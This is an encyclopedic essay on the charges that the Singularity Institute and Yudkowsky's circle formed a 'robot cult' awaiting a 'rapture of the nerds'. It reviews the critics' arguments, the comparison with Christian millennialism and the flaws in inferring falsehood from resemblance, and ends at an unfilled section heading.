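# Charges That the Singularity Institute Was a "Robot Cult" Awaiting a "Rapture of the Nerds"

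## The Singularity Institute, its circle and the meanings of "cult"

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, founded it in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders at first wanted to build a machine smarter than people, but within a few years they worried mainly that somebody would build one carelessly. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

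While the institute still had its old name, critics called it and the online community around Yudkowsky a "robot cult" waiting for a machine god. They called the awaited event the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful from the earth before the end of the world. The critics included a theorist of rhetoric, scholars of religion, novelists, reporters and the writers of a skeptics' wiki. They did not all mean the same thing by "cult", and some of them confused the institute with another organisation.

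### From building the machine to fearing it

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* to reach the Singularity through open-source AI development. By "Singularity" he meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which forecasts fail. He was twenty, and he set 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". The institute was founded that July. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute's tax forms said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for people.

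Hostile readers could easily use the institute's early language against it. In its 2001 notice about its charitable status, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute said it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI. In April 2004 the blogger Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted its description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

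By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the method. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI designs and concluded that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration before that, but had never felt that failure could really happen. Now he decided to write no code until he knew it was safe. In 2003 the institute dropped Flare, a programming language meant to speed up the work. Its tax forms still mentioned developing a self-improving AI until 2012, and even the 2013 version, which put a "positive impact" first, kept the option of building one "as necessary". A critic who wrote in 2005 that these people wanted to bring about the Singularity could therefore cite the institute's own forms, but the charge in 2010 that they were serenely waiting for it would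 have overlooked the change in their approach.

The institute gained money and publicity after it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 that winter. In May 2006 the institute and a Stanford University programme held the first Singularity Summit. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) passed on to his mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, described the event as an exploration of "superintelligence". The Summit became an annual conference and by 2011 drew about 1,000 people. Some speakers were doubters, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research, praised the institute on his blog *The Multiverse According to Ben* (2010) for inviting people whose views diverged strongly from its own.

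The institute found many of its supporters online. SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000, was named after "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling a future technology is. One early member, in *My recollection of how this all got started*, describes it as an offshoot of the extropians list, a meeting place for transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human life and abilities far past their present limits. Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason about technology several levels beyond what they knew, and SL4 was for those who could. According to the history on LessWrong, he tried to teach the list Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, but failed and withdrew to do research. When the research went slowly, he turned to training the people he would need for it. He wrote several hundred linked essays on reasoning,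 known as the Sequences, mostly on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used them to seed his own community site, Less Wrong.

The Singularity Institute openly used Less Wrong, a site that taught clear thinking, to recruit supporters for its cause. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) credits the site with over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local chapters in more than 25 places, and lists "Recruit supporters via LessWrong.com" as an action item. Many charities recruit through their publications, but this arrangement made it easy to suspect that the lessons in reasoning led to a conclusion chosen beforehand.

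### Three senses of "singularity"

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". The first is accelerating change, associated with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, which holds that technology helps create better technology, so progress speeds up. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. The second is the event horizon, which comes from Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who coined the term "Singularity". On this view, nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do, just as a weak chess player cannot foresee a strong player's moves. The third, which Yudkowsky defends, is the intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. It holds that when a machine can improve its own design, each improvement makes it better at making the next.

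Yudkowsky later gave a simple arithmetic version of this last idea to the science journalist John Horgan. Suppose an improvement of size δ makes the AI clever enough to find another of size kδ. If k holds steady below 1, the gains shrink and add up to δ/(1 − k), so at k = ½ the total is only twice the first improvement. If k stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last until the AI reaches a physical limit. Which of these would happen depends on the algorithms, and nobody in 2007 could measure k.

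The strong forms of the three meanings of "Singularity" contradict one another. Extending Kurzweil's curves to 2099 contradicts both Vinge's claim that prediction fails and Good's feedback, which would make progress depart from the curve. A good objection to Kurzweil's graphs may therefore not apply to the institute. Yudkowsky added a "dreaded fourth meaning", in which crazy nerds expect some unspecified huge nerd thing to happen: "It's geek religion, man." He evidently knew the charge well by September 2007.

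### Kurzweil, the university and the institute

Singularity University is a different organisation from the Singularity Institute. Kurzweil was its co-founder and chancellor, according to Singularity University's *Ray Kurzweil*, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, helped him set it up at a NASA research centre. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan's critique of a *New York Times* report on the school, repeats the newspaper's figure of up to $25,000 for a course.

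The same report seems to have misled the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), a post on her blog mathbabe, she cited a 2010 *Times* article "about the Singularity Institute's opening" as proof of close ties between the institute and Google's founders. The institute had opened ten years earlier, and The New Atlantis describes the *Times* article as a narrow piece on Kurzweil and the university. Two days after O'Neil's post, a Google employee who had once taken a month off to work at the institute pointed out the mix-up in a comment. He said Google and the institute had no official connections, though plenty of unofficial ones.

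The mistake undermines only part of O'Neil's argument. She wrote that the institute's people were "infiltrating Google", and asked what happens when believers in a Singularity control a powerful company. This relied on the link to Google's founders, which was the university's and not the institute's. But she also objected to the elitism of a passage that did come from the institute, in which its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, told readers they could do more good as a "philanthropic banker" than as a charity worker.

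Horgan made the same sort of mistake when he interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he admits that the interview "didn't go well" because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. In the written interview that follows, Yudkowsky lists the differences. He says that nobody can use Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when AI will arrive, and that humans merging with machines are an unlikely source of the first superhuman minds. He also says that a good outcome will not come by default, so it is false to tell people they are on course for wonderful times. This last difference is the hardest to reconcile with the charge of a cult of salvation.

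Still, outsiders had some excuse for the confusion. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page names Kurzweil and Thiel as founders of the conference alongside the institute, and Kurzweil is on the programme every year from 2006 to 2012. LittleSis, a database of the connections of powerful people, lists him as holding an unspecified position at the institute. Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit*, an event notice from 2010, called Kurzweil and Thiel the founders of the institute itself. When the university bought the Summit in December 2012, the institute agreed to give up its own name, and MIRI (2013) gave "brand confusion" as the reason.

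### What people mean by "cult"

In everyday speech, "cult" is mostly an insult. A guest on the Clearer Thinking podcast repeats one social theorist's definition, "a religion I don't like", and remarks that people who use the label can reveal more about themselves than about the group. They usually mean, roughly, a group that demands excessive devotion and shields its leader or doctrine from challenge, and most of the institute's accusers meant something close to that.

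Sociologists of religion have used "cult" more neutrally. Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, who did much to establish the usage around 1980, called a group a sect if it had broken away from an existing church and a cult if its beliefs were new to the society around it. In this sense a cult need not harm anyone or have a tyrannical leader. Many scholars now prefer "new religious movement" because "cult" has become pejorative. Stark and Bainbridge also graded cults by how much they organise people, from audiences who only read and listen, through paying clients, to full movements. If the label fitted Less Wrong at all, most of its 100,000 monthly visitors would have been an audience.

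Writers who warn the public about cults judge groups by their conduct. Butterflies and Wheels' *What cults are* says that a cult can form around almost any cause, including a business plan or a health fad. It takes its test from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton: a charismatic leader with little accountability, a programme of coercive persuasion, and exploitation of the members. The skeptical blog at The NESS also says that most of the warning signs have nothing to do with what the group believes. Its examples include doctrine that the leaders reveal only when a member is "ready" and the rule that anyone who leaves must be in the wrong.

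In October 2007, a critic of the institute quoted *The Guru Papers*, by Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad, in the comments at Amor Mundi, the blog of the rhetorician Dale Carrico. The book defines a cult as a group whose leader is unchallengeable and considered infallible. A commenter calling himself "Utilitarian" answered that no such leader existed. He named Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and half a dozen others, and said they criticised one another's ideas substantially, though he granted that three of them had some excessively uncritical fans. This seems a fair description of people who wrote about superhuman AI. It is a weaker defence of the institute, which had one central theorist, because its supporters could have treated him as infallible whatever Bostrom or Kurzweil thought.

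### Three charges under one name

The critics were making at least three accusations, often in the same breath. One is that the beliefs have the shape of a religion, in particular a millenarian one, which expects an imminent and total transformation that ends the present order. Another is that the group behaves like a cult. The remaining charge is political: whatever its members believe and however they treat each other, their ideas flatter the powerful or draw money and attention away from people who need help now. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, fits two of them into a few words when he calls the subculture "an often racist cult". (His chronology also has Less Wrong coming before the institute.)

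Either the "robot cult" charge or the "rapture" charge could be true without the other, since a movement can await the end of the world without a guru, and a guru can run a yoga school without having any view on the subject.

One can test the comparison with religion by reading the texts and asking how far the likeness goes. "Utilitarian" conceded some of the likeness but said one would have to examine the substance anyway. Yudkowsky was blunter. When Horgan put it to him that the Singularity was an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, he replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. One of O'Neil's commenters made the same point with an example from mathematics, saying that a crank's proof of a conjecture is no evidence about whether the conjecture is true. Likewise, whether I. J. Good's feedback loop happens does not depend on who hopes for it. This argument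 defends the forecast but does not answer the charge about how the group behaves.

Testing that charge requires other evidence, about how the leaders take criticism, who can overrule them, where the money goes and what former members report. The record from the period is mixed. One of O'Neil's readers thought Less Wrong's appeals for money and enjoyment of unorthodox beliefs were cult-like, but its welcome for vigorous criticism of the leaders was not. The institute's formal accountability was weak, by its own account. In August 2011 it was still planning to adopt a whistleblower policy, publish audited accounts and grow to five independent board members, and it had reported $118,803 in thefts for 2009. That looks more like a badly run small charity than a cult, though a group with few checks on its leaders is also easier to turn into a cult. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a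 later Asterisk article by a member of the community, describes the community as "remarkably functional" as a whole but some groups inside it as "wildly dysfunctional". It uses "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over the word "cult".

The political charge depends partly on who gained funding or influence and what went without. It also depends on values, which are harder to settle with evidence. "Utilitarian" suspected that part of Carrico's complaint was simply that transhumanists did not share his politics. He may have been right, but a political disagreement can still be serious.

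### Main accusations and replies by date

- **October 2007:** Carrico sets out his case against what he calls superlative futurology, and his commenters argue over whether the movement has a guru.
- **December 2007:** Yudkowsky publishes his own account of how causes turn into cults.
- **June 2010:** Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* includes a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project", modelled on the institute's plans.
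- **July 2010:** Yudkowsky deletes a Less Wrong post, later famous as Roko's basilisk, and gives critics their favourite exhibit.
- **May 2012:** Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explains, on Less Wrong itself, why GiveWell will not recommend the institute.
- **January 2013:** The institute announces its new name. O'Neil's post appears the next day.
- **October 2025:** Watkins repeats the cult charge in the *New Statesman*, in a review of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

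## The comparison between the singularity and the Christian rapture

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes the line to sum up what novelists usually expect of the event, transcendence without the mysticism. By 2008 the joke was in general use, in several wordings. Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), the introduction to a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, uses "the rapture of the geeks". Richard Dooling, a law professor, published *Rapture for the Geeks* the same year. In September 2012 the science-fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel about a technophobe on a jury that decides which inventions to release.

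The novelists did not mean the phrase purely as an insult. In an online discussion with Jon Lebkowsky, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence" and said that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters. An *Economist* article reprinted in Programmable Mutter's *The Singularity is Nigh!* credits the phrase to "one unkind critic" of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out seven years after MacLeod's novel.

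### What Rapture believers expect

The Rapture is a doctrine of some Protestants, above all American evangelicals. They expect dead Christians to rise and, together with living believers, go up "in the clouds, to meet the Lord in the air", in the words of Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. The doctrine belongs to premillennialism, the belief that the world will get terrible before Christ returns to rule it. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter by the transhumanist James Hughes in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains the sequence. The Antichrist presides over a time of Tribulations, God rescues the righteous, and Christ returns to defeat evil, judge the resurrected and set up his kingdom.

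Believers disagree about whether the Rapture comes before the tribulation. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson put the Rapture first, with almost no warning, followed by seven years of tribulation for the people who remain. The popular *Left Behind* novels are named after those people.

Christians also disagree about whether people can help bring about the millennium. Most premillennialists think that nothing people do will change the date or the outcome, so the best a believer can do is save souls before the end. Postmillennialists think people must first accomplish certain things, and this belief inspired some of the campaigns against slavery and alcohol. The word "rapture" therefore suggests a passivity that is absent from much Christian hope for the millennium.

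### Five supposed matches

The easiest similarity to document is that both the rapture and the singularity have been predicted to come soon. Lindsey thought the last events could come within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948. In 1993, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41% of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050.

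The idea of a chosen few comes mainly from Kurzweil and from Hans Moravec, a computer scientist who wrote two books about robots succeeding humanity. In Hughes's account in the 2008 chapter, people with the foresight to take up life extension early would survive until they could move their minds into machines, and everyone else might be "left behind". Hughes reads Moravec as describing damnation for late adopters. Moravec writes that an entity that cannot keep up with its neighbours will probably get eaten, and that this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on "slow Earth".

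The Rapture saves only a chosen few, but the institute's main scenario had no such group. Friendly AI was meant to benefit everyone, and an unfriendly machine would kill its programmers too. Cathy O'Neil did accuse the institute's circle of something similar in mathbabe's *Singularity Institute and Google what are their plans* (2013), which mocked techie men who saw themselves as "joining up with gods" through their superior intelligence. But she was criticizing their belief that they were fit to save others, rather than a belief that only they would be saved.

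The rapture and the singularity, at least as Moravec and Kurzweil describe it, are most alike in promising new bodies and victory over death. Paul promises that believers will change "in the twinkling of an eye" and receive imperishable bodies. Lindsey adds that the new bodies will not age or feel pain. Moravec and Kurzweil expect "uploading", in which a machine copies the pattern of a person's mind and runs it in a robot or a virtual world. They regard the copy as being as good as the original because they think a person is a pattern, not a particular body. They also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them. Many of the institute's early supporters came from transhumanist circles that shared the hope of very long life, but the institute saw this as something to be gained by solving the problem of Friendly AI, not as something already on its way.

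A superhuman judge is harder to find in the singularity. Christ judges the dead by their righteousness, whereas Moravec's robots eat the slow whether or not they are wicked. The catastrophe the institute feared would also fall on everyone, whatever they had believed. The deleted post of July 2010 described the closest thing to a judge in the institute's circle, a machine known as Roko's basilisk that might punish people who had failed to help create it.

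Some enthusiasts welcomed the comparison. The Mormon Transhumanist Association published its own list of parallels between the Millennium and the Singularity in 2006, and included in it the idea that resurrection might be an ordinance that people perform for each other. John Smart, who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, likes to compare his vision of a linked global mind with the "Omega Point" of the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin. Kurzweil put a picture of himself in his 2005 book dressed up as a street prophet, holding a sign with the book's title. Most Singularitarians, according to Hughes, reject the comparison angrily. (Singularitarians are people who expect the Singularity and, in some uses of the word, work to bring it about.)

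### Critics with an argument behind the joke

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to this outlook before most people had heard of it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) describes six beliefs that he calls "cybernetic totalism". The first five include the ideas that people are only patterns of information and that Darwin's theory explains all creativity. The sixth is that computers will soon become the masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. He calls this an "eschatological cataclysm", eschatology being religious doctrine about the end of the world.

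Lanier also argued that if computers are to design their own successors, somebody has to write the software that starts the process, and people had given no evidence that they could. Believers therefore hoped that fast enough machines would somehow evolve the software themselves. But faster hardware had not produced better software. Ten years earlier his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files, and his new, far more powerful one needed all night. Large programs are brittle, and the work of running them often grows faster than their size. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots. He also noted that the parts of a system that change quickly tend not to change much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, for example, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

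Readers can judge this argument about computers without taking a view on religion. Its premise about software has held up poorly, because language models now write working programs, though its complaint about bloat is still familiar to computer users. Lanier also wrote that deciding which beings deserve our empathy is "ultimately a matter of faith", and acknowledged that he excluded computers on faith.

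Lanier returned to the subject in "The First Church of Robotics", a 2010 *New York Times* essay, which The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* excerpts. He says computer scientists are as frightened of death as anyone else and want an answer to it, and that the result is "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture".

Zorpette had made this point more sharply two years earlier. He noticed that believers were willing to predict marvels "in a period so conveniently short" that they might themselves live forever. A conscious computer 400 years from now would not help someone who is afraid of dying, so he wants it within 25. Zorpette thought machine consciousness was a matter of time, and so did three of the scientists who wrote for the issue, although they doubted that uploading would come soon enough to save anyone alive at the time. He also granted that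 some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff".

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the comparison its most systematic form. He calls the outlook of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others "Apocalyptic AI". In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he finds in their books the same elements as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: a world divided in two (mind and body in place of good and evil), a feeling of alienation, an imminent and inevitable new world, and purified bodies to live in it. He also argues that these beliefs result from the Judaeo-Christian culture around them. As evidence, he points to Japanese writers on robots, who he says drew on a different religion and told a different story. In Japan, Shinto priests once performed rituals when industrial robots arrived in factories, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have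 the Buddha-nature.

Geraci thinks that religious ideas in popular science books affect who funds robotics and why, and that the public should therefore discuss them openly, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He is not trying to refute anybody. He can also quote Kurzweil himself, who called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion.

In a 2011 abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, the logicians Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord try to refute belief in the Singularity. They say that a belief about something weighty and unseen can rest on argument or proof (rationalism), direct perception (empiricism), or neither (fideism, the view that one ought to believe without evidence or even against it). They say that the arguments for a Singularity within a century fail and that perception counts against it, because a sharp toddler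 "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse. They conclude that the belief is fideistic, which they regard as barely respectable even in religion.

Chatbots have since made the toddler example obsolete. But the scheme was doubtful anyway, because it has no obvious place for someone who gives the Singularity a one-in-five chance on partial evidence. Most forecasts of new things rest on partial evidence. In 1935 nobody had seen a nuclear weapon or could have proved that one would work, but a physicist who took the possibility seriously would not have been acting on faith.

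Two other writers compared the doctrines directly. Wesley Smith published a list of eight parallels in First Things, a religious magazine, on 20 May 2011, the day before the radio preacher Harold Camping expected Judgment Day. They include a specific moment in time, the defeat of death, a new age of harmony, and glorified bodies. Smith compares the prophecy that the lion will lie down with the lamb to the transhumanist wish to "uplift" animals until they become moral agents. Some of the points assume what they should show, such as the one that contrasts religion with the "quasi religion" of materialism. Still, Smith draws only the modest conclusion that transhumanists who were laughing at Camping live in a glass house.

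Ronald Cole-Turner's comparison appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, in the same issue as Hughes's 2012 article. He found that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the great changes will come within a generation and in distinct stages, and that we can know the stages beforehand. They disagree about the cause. For Lindsey, God does nearly everything and technology mostly makes matters worse, while for Kurzweil human technology starts the whole process. Cole-Turner warned against overstating this difference, because in Kurzweil's account, too, humans play only a minor part once a greater intelligence takes over.

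Hardly any of these critics were writing about the Singularity Institute. Lanier names Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler in his manifesto, and the excerpt from his later essay is about Singularity University. Geraci concentrates on Moravec and Kurzweil, and cites Singularity University to show how far their ideas had spread. Smith and Cole-Turner write mostly about Kurzweil, and the Bringsjords name no futurist in their abstract. Zorpette names Kurzweil and mentions "an annual conference at Stanford", presumably the Singularity Summit, but does not name the organiser.

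The exceptions are O'Neil, Hughes in 2012, and Horgan. Horgan introduced his interview with Yudkowsky by comparing him to Francis Collins, the geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as another smart person who believes things Horgan finds preposterous. This is a weak argument, but Horgan at least directed it at the right person.

### From likeness to falsehood

People who repeat the joke often conclude that the Singularity will not happen because it is like the Rapture. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot draws a similar conclusion about more recent warnings. Thelot calls the AI apocalypse "no different" from earlier ones and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

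Nuclear war is a good test of this reasoning because it would also resemble a biblical apocalypse, with fire from the sky and a few survivors in a ruined world. Lindsey thought that the fire and brimstone of prophecy were nuclear weapons, but nobody concludes from the resemblance that the missiles are imaginary. Hughes likewise distinguishes fear of a nuclear war, which rests on "all-too-real possibility", from fear of a prophesied supernatural event. He adds that apocalyptic anxiety was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

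The inference works only if the reasons for rejecting the Rapture also apply to the Singularity. A sceptic rejects the Rapture because it needs a God who intervenes and because its timetable comes from decoding scripture. Neither objection applies to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. That idea may be wrong, but showing this would require examining the feedback, as Lanier did when he asked where the software would come from. Smith, writing for a religious magazine, could hardly have used the inference himself, since many Christians would not see a likeness to Christian hope as a defect.

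The defenders' lists of differences have a similar weakness. Steven Kaas, author of the blog *Black Belt Bayesian*, wrote one of the best-known replies, "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". The blog's old link is dead, but *Steven Kaas*, by yass, enye-word and colleagues, directs readers to archived copies. Hughes quotes another reply from Wikipedia's page on Singularitarianism and presumes that a Singularitarian wrote it. That reply lists two similarities, millenarianism and transcendence, and ten differences, including naturalism, an uncertain outcome, human causes, no privilege for insiders, no revenge on unbelievers and a justification based on evidence.

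Neither the list of ten differences and two similarities nor Smith's list of eight similarities settles the comparison by count alone. Critics also dispute some of the ten differences, especially the one about evidence. The uncertain outcome and the dependence on human action are better points, but they fit the institute's view much better than Kurzweil's, since he insists that his trends have continued unhindered through wars and depressions.

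### A wish behind the forecast

A more careful critic would say the likeness shows that people believe in the Singularity because they fear death and want rescue, and so are likely to overrate any evidence that rescue is coming. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Hughes cites, noticed that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime. If forecasters followed only the evidence, one would not expect their predicted dates to track their ages.

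Evidence of this sort can lower the probability of a forecast without refuting it. Suppose, for example, that a reader gives the Singularity a 20% chance of happening this century, or odds of 1 to 4, and then discovers that its advocates tell a story in the shape of religious salvation. How far the odds should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding such a story if the Singularity is coming divided by the chance of finding it if it is not. If the ratio is one half, the odds fall to 1 to 8, and the probability to 1 in 9, or about 11%.

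So the comparison is a reason to take the forecast less seriously, but not to dismiss it. How much less depends on the ratio. At 0.9 the probability falls only to about 18%, and at 0.1 it falls to about 2%. People who agree about every resemblance to the Rapture may still disagree about this ratio, and so about whether the comparison is devastating or trivial.

One reason to put the ratio well below one is that, if no Singularity were coming, the people who still predicted it would mostly be those who badly wanted it, and their story would look like a wish. Kelly's pattern of convenient dates supports this. On the other hand, a machine far more intelligent than people might really be able to cure diseases and stop ageing, so a true forecast would contain some of the same promises as a religion. Geraci's thesis also moves the ratio back towards one, though he did not offer it for that purpose.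 If Western culture gives an apocalyptic shape to whatever people say about intelligent machines, we should expect that shape whether the forecast is true or false.

How much reason a reader has to lower the 20% estimate also depends on how they reached it. Someone who trusted Kurzweil has good reason to lower it a lot, because testimony is weaker evidence when the witness strongly wants it to be true. Someone who worked through Good's argument has much less reason to lower it. The discount applies only once, because Lanier, Zorpette, Geraci and Smith all point to the same resemblance. Halving the odds for each of them would count one observation four times and put the estimate below 2%.

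The institute's obvious reply is that after 2002 Yudkowsky expected disaster by default, not rescue, and that it asked people for work instead of faith. This is a good answer to Zorpette, because a man who wants to live forever has no motive to believe that machines will probably kill him. The charge of wishful thinking fits the hopeful Yudkowsky of 2000 better.

The reply has limits. Frightening beliefs can also be attractive, especially to people who believe they are among the few who can prevent the catastrophe. O'Neil's jibe about gods was aimed at this attraction, and it applies even if believers are not cheerful. The contrast between work and faith is also less clear than it sounds. Churches ask for money, and the appeal that O'Neil quoted likewise told readers that most of them could best help save the world by donating to an organisation such as the institute.

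Optimists offered a different defence. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a post on a blog for enthusiasts, called the Singularity "the opposite of religion" because it rests on confidence in human skill rather than supernatural powers. That answers the charge of believing in miracles but not the charge of wishful thinking, since people can be just as wishful about human skill. Some optimists did behave rather like a church. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to send messages about the Singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier.

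### Failed prophecies as a reference class

The third inference is based on the record of past predictions rather than on motives. People have predicted the end of the present world many times and have always been wrong. The followers of William Miller found a timetable in the Book of Revelation in the nineteenth century, Lindsey's 40 years ended in about 1988, and Camping's day has also passed. If the Singularity is one more prediction of this kind, it looks very unlikely to come true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 after n failures. After fifty failed prophecies, the next one would have a chance of about 2%.

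The formula's result depends on which predictions are on the list. Miller, Lindsey and Camping all worked out their dates from the Bible, so their failures are excellent evidence against doing that but weaker evidence about forecasts that rest on a physical mechanism. One could as easily put the Singularity on a list of predicted inventions, some of which arrived, or on a list of predictions about artificial intelligence, which had a poor record when Lanier was writing. The likeness to the Rapture does not settle which list to use. Forecasts that everyone will die raise a further difficulty, because people can only look back on the ones that failed.

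Warnings that lead people to act are especially hard to judge afterwards, because the action may have prevented the harm. Hughes discusses the Millennium Bug, the fear that old software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Some Christians saw it as a sign of the End Times, and some secular people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their computer systems, and the day passed without incident. Many analysts think the work prevented serious failures, though the need for so much spending remains controversial. Including the Millennium Bug in a list of failed apocalypses would mean treating a real software fault as a superstition.

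The comparison is more useful as a guide to what believers do when a date passes. Cole-Turner points out that the first Christians expected the general resurrection within a few decades, and that later generations kept their faith but revised the date. He expected that believers in the Singularity might revise theirs too. Any forecaster should change a date when new evidence comes in, so revision alone is not a fault. It becomes suspicious when believers remain just as confident after every missed date, which one can check against the institute's own forecasts.

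### A transhumanist's partial concession

Hughes accepted more of the comparison than most insiders did. In the 2008 chapter, he argues that millennial habits of thought are ancient, appear in cultures all over the world, and inevitably affect anyone who thinks about utopia or catastrophe. He lists four errors they produce: a manic tendency to expect paradise, a depressive tendency to expect ruin, a fatalistic belief that nothing one does will matter, and a messianic conviction that particular people, groups or projects have a unique part to play in history.

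He does not conclude that the forecasts are false. He says that a realistic assessment may justify great optimism or pessimism, and that individuals occasionally do change history. He recommends a sort of cognitive therapy, in which people who think about catastrophe ask themselves whether they are ignoring evidence that contradicts their story. He also sees some good in millennial feeling, because it can push slow institutions to act.

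The four errors describe the institute better than the word "rapture" does. Its plan in 2000 could be charged with utopian optimism, and its later outlook with excessive pessimism. It was never fatalistic, since it asked for support on the grounds that the right work might change the outcome. The messianic error is the one that fits. In the *Zygon* article, Hughes called the institute the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism and described its attempt to build a protective machine as "semi-monastic" and as a form of magical thinking. He also wrote that he had already analysed Yudkowsky and the institute in this way in a 2008 chapter, but that chapter names neither of them.

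Hughes was not a neutral judge, because he belonged to the movement's left wing. In the same article he complains that libertarians and Singularitarians, backed by Peter Thiel's money, campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association. His phrase "magical thinking" is also more of an insult than an argument, because he does not explain why a small group of researchers could not find a way to make an AI safe.

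Hughes's complaint about politics has more substance. He thought that all four errors lead people to underrate collective action, and that believers in a special mission care more about approval for the mission than about winning support for a policy. He also warned that people who give particular scientists a special place in their story of the end may turn to violence. In 2011, anarchist groups opposed to nanotechnology, which had claimed a shooting and several attempted bombings, listed the institute itself among dozens of targets. Hughes wanted governments to regulate whole fields of technology. He described Singularitarians as thinking that governments were too slow and stupid to prevent a catastrophe, and that only a small group of computer scientists could make the first superintelligence friendly. Readers can judge whether this is a good strategy without deciding whether it is a religion.

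## Dale Carrico's critique of "superlative futurology"

Hughes thought that people with a special mission underrate ordinary politics. Dale Carrico, his friend and colleague, built a critique around that complaint. Carrico trained in analytic philosophy, took a doctorate in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and later lectured there. In 2005 he and Hughes argued for a guaranteed basic income on the same conference panel. From 2004 to 2008 he was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom had co-founded. So he knew the people he attacked, and several of them argued back in the comments on his blog, Amor Mundi.

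Carrico (2007), in *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, gave two reasons for spending so much time on groups he considered tiny and silly. Their ideas suited powerful interests and so got more attention than the groups' size deserved. The groups also said openly what more respectable people only half believed, much as Ayn Rand's novels state the case for free markets more bluntly than any finance minister would. In a later summary, in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he added that most modern reactionary movements began as marginal groups of "cocksure white boys".

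Carrico's blog popularised the phrase "Robot Cult". In a post of 29 October 2007 he called the Singularity Institute "something like Robot Cult Ground Zero". He used the phrase just as freely for transhumanists in general, extropians, and people who hoped technology would let them live forever. His main charge was political, despite the word "cult". He often mentioned gurus and True Believers, but most of his evidence came from futurists' writing, and he said much less about how any organisation treated its members.

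### Three attributes of God and three goals

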